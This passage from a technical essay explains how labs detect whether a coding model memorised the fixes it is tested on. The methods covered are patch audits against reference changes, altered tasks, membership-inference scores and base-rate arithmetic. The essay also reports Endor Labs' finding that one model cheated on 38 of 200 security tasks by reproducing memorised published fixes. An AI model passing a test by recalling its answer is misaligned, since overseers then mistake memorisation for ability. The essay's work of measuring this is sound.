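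The all-files measure probably exaggerates the gap, because fixes in the comparison sets seem to change more files. If every fix changed only one file, the two measures would give the same result. They nearly do for SWE-bench Verified, but not for BeetleBox. On the at-least-one measure, the gap is smaller, with 73% for SWE-bench Verified and 34% to 43% for the comparison sets. When given the file paths, the model did slightly better on the January SWE-rebench tasks than on SWE-bench Verified.

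The remaining gap is large, but some of it could come from familiarity with the codebase. Bug reports often mention a function or include an error trace, and a model that knows Django well can guess the file from these details.

If a lab tests a model by asking which file the fix changed, the usual false positive on internal code would come from a model trained on the repository from before the fix. Given the description "Restarted runs repeat some examples", the model could infer that the problem is in the data loader, and it would already know where that file is. The test would produce a false negative if the fix was in an unexpected file and the model had learned about the fix from a chat message that didn't name the file. A lab would learn more by asking for something that only the fix introduced, such as the arbitrary name "resume_cursor".

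Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April 2026. The test used BrowseComp, which asks models to find obscure information on the web. According to the system card, the model got 24.0% of the questions right without web access or extended reasoning. In some of its longer answers, it worked out the solution from general knowledge, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among shorter answers a better upper limit on memorisation. A lab could likewise ask for the cause of each bug without providing the code, and count only short answers.

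### Comparing the model's patch with the reference

Testers can also check the patches a model writes during the test for signs of memorisation. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic does this for the public benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. It had tried to filter benchmark material out of the training data but still saw some signs of memorisation in all three.

A Claude model audits each patch by comparing it with the reference change and estimating the probability that the tested model remembered the solution. It looks for identical code where other solutions were possible and for comments with the same distinctive wording. It is instructed to discount similarities that any competent programmer's solution would have. A separate rule flags patches that copy a lot of the reference's comments.

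Anthropic then removes every task on which any compared model had an attempt that scored above a threshold, and recalculates each model's pass rate on the remaining tasks. Because no single threshold is clearly right, it repeats this across the whole range of thresholds. On the full benchmarks, Mythos Preview leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.5 to 24.4 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.7, which removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark, that lead shrinks by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

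Rescoring models without the flagged tasks gives fairly good evidence about one model's lead over another, but weaker evidence about either model's true score. Patches that pass tend to look more like the reference than patches that fail, so false positives mostly remove tasks the model solved. Suppose a model has seen none of 100 fixes and passes 60 of the tasks, and the auditor wrongly flags ten of the passing patches. The model's score falls from 60% to 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the lab may wrongly attribute the drop to contamination.

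The results for different thresholds also suggest that Mythos Preview remembered some answers. As Anthropic raises the threshold and puts flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fall, while Mythos Preview's stays roughly level. The flagged tasks are therefore harder for the older models. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of their solutions, although it could also be better at hard tasks.

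Even a convincing match with the reference change does not show that the model needed to remember it to solve the task. On one task, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference change and reproduced its exact helper functions. It might well have passed without recalling the change.

The security company Endor Labs checks for cheating in its test of 200 security-related coding tasks. It confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of them, almost always because the model had memorised the published fix. Endor Labs points out that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this.

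Text comparison also misses solutions that a model has remembered but written differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave Olmo 3 the opening lines of functions from one stage of its training and let it write the rest. A coding agent then ran each original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. They gave the same openings to a version of the model from before that stage, to find out which functions it could write without the extra exposure.

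Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the larger Olmo 3 model reproduced in this sense. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model wrote a completely restructured function with the same logic, while the earlier version wrote something unrelated. Text comparison also flagged many functions wrongly: 66.9% of those it flagged did not behave like the original, because they shared only standard code or comments with it.

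Running the code cannot replace the auditor in a bug-fixing test, because any correct patch behaves like the reference. The auditor must check whether the patch includes arbitrary details that the task and the old code do not supply. On internal code, this check might give a false positive if a patch matches the reference because it follows the lab's standard way to save progress, with standard comments, or because a successor model has inherited its predecessor's style. It might give a false negative if an agent remembers to save the random seed and the loader's position but writes the code in its own way.

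A model can also fail to use a fix it has seen. *BenchChecker* examined 30 tasks that none of the ten leading submissions solved, even though the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Changing the task so that the old answer is wrong

If a lab suspects a model remembers an answer, it can change the question so the remembered answer is wrong. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, after finding most of its questions and answers in the training data. Researchers altered 100 questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memory probably contributed little to the original scores.

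For the data loader, the lab could change the old code so that each of several machines keeps its own position in the data. The merged fix, which saves one position, would then fail. A model that submits it anyway is probably relying on memory, but it might instead be following the lab's usual convention without noticing the difference. The test gives a false negative if the model remembers the fix but reads the altered task carefully and adapts. The lab should give both versions to a model that has seen neither, to check whether the alteration made the task harder.

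### Comparing probabilities

A lab can measure how well its model predicts the text of a fix, which outsiders often cannot do. Membership inference uses such measurements to estimate whether a text was in the training data. The simplest score is the loss that Cursor measured on its codebase, averaged over the tokens. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, but a short, conventional patch has a low loss even if the model has never seen it. The lab therefore needs to compare the loss on the fix with the loss on similar code that the model has not seen.

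Suppose the model's loss on the data-loader fix is 0.40. The lab collects 200 changes that are newer than all the training data and resemble the fix in size, language and purpose. If 20 of them have a loss of 0.40 or less, a loss threshold that flags the fix would also flag about 10% of unseen changes. If only one does, the fix is worth investigating further.

Most tokens in a patch are brackets, keywords and repeated names, which the model predicts well in any case. Min-K%, another score, uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) applies it to programming solutions:

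score = (1/K) Σ log p(token | the text before it), summed over the K least probable tokens.

A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. In a ten-token line, eight tokens might be easy to predict, with log-probabilities of −0.1 each, while the two tokens of an arbitrary name have −5 and −3. With K set to two tokens, or 20% of the line, the score is the average of the name's two values, −4. If training on the line raises those values to −1 and −0.6, the score rises by 3.2 to −0.8. The average over all ten tokens rises by only 0.64, from −0.88 to −0.24.

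A lab can reduce the effect of coding conventions by comparing the model's loss before and after the suspect training stage. If the loss falls by 0.30 on the reference change but by only 0.08 on comparable unseen changes, exposure might explain the difference of 0.22. Conventions that the model could already predict before that stage would not contribute to this difference.

### How well these scores work on code

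Researchers often measure a membership test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which code files a model had trained on. The teams developed their methods on two StarCoder2 models, and the organisers also tested the methods on Mellum, which the teams had not been able to use. The files were in five programming languages, and the files the models had not trained on came from a collection without exact or near copies of the training data.

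The winning method, SERSEM, had an AUC of 0.773 on the smaller StarCoder2 model and 0.753 on Mellum. It gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and notes such as "TODO", and it also uses the model's internal activations. The other methods were only slightly better than guessing. On StarCoder2, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.597 and the average loss had 0.594, so focusing on the tokens that were hardest to predict barely helped.

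Research on other models gives similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched seen and unseen texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68 across all types of text. For code, the average AUC over nearly all the methods was 0.56 in Python and 0.59 in Java. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed after that.

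*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. A model trained on each text only once, among a huge number of others, may retain little trace of it. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases, which makes them harder to tell apart. A lab's repository has a lot of this overlap because engineers reuse each other's code.

Some training data is much easier to detect. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the five best methods in OLMo-Detect had an average AUC of 0.97 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training examples that a lab makes from pull requests also have a fixed format, so they might be easier to detect than ordinary code files, but Shi and colleagues did not test any such examples.

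Small fixes are especially hard to detect from probabilities. *BenchChecker* describes a one-line Astropy fix that replaces the value "1" with the variable "right". Loss-based scores were almost the same for the old and new versions. If the data-loader fix changed one line in a long file, a lab that measured the loss on the whole file would probably miss the model's exposure to it. The lab could also get a false negative if the model had learned the fix from a chat message, since that might not make the exact code more probable.

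*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises tasks a model has seen from the model's perplexity, its pass rate and the similarity of its code to the reference. The researchers train it using a separate model that they fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, so they know which tasks that model has seen. The classifier found more than 65% of 108 tasks known to be in the training data of StarCoder-7B.

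If a contamination test counts passing a task as evidence that the model has seen it, removing the flagged tasks will lower the score even when there was no contamination. A lab that removes tasks to correct a score should leave the pass rate out of the test.

### Detecting date or style instead of exposure

Many impressive results for membership inference come from comparisons in which the seen and unseen texts differ in more than whether the model saw them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that if all the unseen texts are newer, one can tell the groups apart by estimating each text's date, without consulting the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, checked six datasets from earlier research with a simple word-counting classifier and found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all of them.

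A lab that uses recent changes as its unseen comparison can mistake a change in coding practices for evidence that the model saw the older changes. Suppose its engineers introduced a new configuration library in May, after the training data ended. The model's loss is higher on the newer changes because they use the library's unfamiliar names. The older changes will then look as though the model had seen them, including those that the lab kept out of training.

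Differences between the groups can also hide exposure. Shi and colleagues repeated their tests without matching the texts, and one method's AUC changed by as much as 0.42. On the same collection of mathematical web pages, one loss-based method's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31.

A lab can train a word-counting classifier to check whether the changes in the model's training data differ in wording from the changes outside it. If the classifier can separate the two groups, a difference in the model's loss between them proves little, because the wording could account for it. The lab can avoid this problem by withholding a random selection of changes from training and using them as the comparison group.

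Correcting for differences in wording can introduce new ones. Katzy and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier and kept only the files it put in the wrong group, but reversing the classifier's answers could still separate those files. A method trained on the labelled files might have learned some of this reversed pattern, so SERSEM's lead may not come entirely from detecting exposure.

### Combining the model's answers with the repository's history

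*BenchChecker* needs only a model's text answers and a public repository's history. It first tests whether the model trained on the repository at all. It looks for passages that occur repeatedly in that repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It then gives the model the text before that word and counts how often the model supplies it. The probability of getting at least k correct words out of n by chance is

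p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n, and P₀ is the chance of a correct answer for a repository the model has not seen.

If P₀ is 0.1 and the model gets 6 out of 20 words right, p is about 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence of training on the repository. If P₀ is 0.2, the same result gives a p of 0.20, which is very weak evidence. *BenchChecker* worked best with P₀ at about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, because Java code is more regular. An internal repository with strict conventions may need an even higher P₀, which the lab could estimate from a new project that none of its models have trained on.

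*BenchChecker* then looks for each fix in the last snapshot before the cutoff. If the code has changed too much to compare directly, it runs the benchmark's tests on the later version. Across six benchmarks and three models with known training data, the complete method had AUCs of around 0.9, while loss-based scores were mostly close to 0.5.

*BenchChecker*'s advantage in that comparison comes from dates and public records. It does not query the model about individual fixes, so the comparison does not show that a model's answers reveal which fixes it has seen. A lab with good records can check directly which snapshot it used. It would get a false positive if it assumed that training had used the latest snapshot when the real one was older than the fix, or a false negative if it had left the repository out but trained on agent logs containing the fix.

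### What a flagged task means

Suppose a model has seen 10% of a lab's test tasks. A test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 tasks, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unseen | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The probability that the model has seen a task is 57% (60/105) if the task is flagged and 4.5% (40/895) if it isn't. The test rarely flags unseen tasks, but 43% of its flags are wrong because unseen tasks outnumber seen ones by nine to one.

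Few of the probability scores are this accurate on code. If a test's scores for seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width, SERSEM, with an AUC of about 0.77, would catch 28% of seen files while wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. A test with an AUC of 0.60 would catch about 10% at the same false alarm rate. The table assumes that the model has seen 10% of the tasks.

| Test | Seen tasks caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged task was seen | Chance that an unflagged task was seen |
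|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| The same test on very conventional code | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| AUC of 0.77 | 28% | 5% | 38% | 7.8% |
| AUC of 0.60 | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |

With an AUC of 0.60, an unflagged task is hardly less likely to be contaminated than a task nobody has tested.

The chance that a flagged task is contaminated also depends on how common contamination is. With the original test, that chance is 11% if the model saw 1% of all tasks and 89% if it saw 40%. A lab that has trained on its whole repository should therefore take a flag more seriously than one that has carefully excluded the repository from training.

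Adding a second test can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, there is a 94% probability that the model has seen a task that both tests flag. But on internal code the mistakes are probably related. A conventional patch has a low loss and also resembles the reference, so it may trigger both tests even if the model hasn't seen the reference change.

Removing flagged tasks reduces contamination without eliminating it. Suppose the model has seen 10% of the tasks, and it passes 95% of those and 55% of the others, so its overall score is 59%. Suppose also that removing the flagged tasks lowers the seen share to about 5%. If the test flags passed and failed tasks equally often within each group, the score on the remaining tasks is about 57%, still two points above the model's score on unseen tasks.

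The lab may not need to know which tasks the model has seen, only how many. It can estimate that share from the proportion of tasks that the test flags:

share seen = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.105 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct answer. If the lab knows both error rates exactly, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 1,000 tasks. With 41 tasks, the number in OpenAI's debugging evaluation, it is about 17 points, so the lab could not distinguish a model that had seen four of the fixes from one that had seen none.
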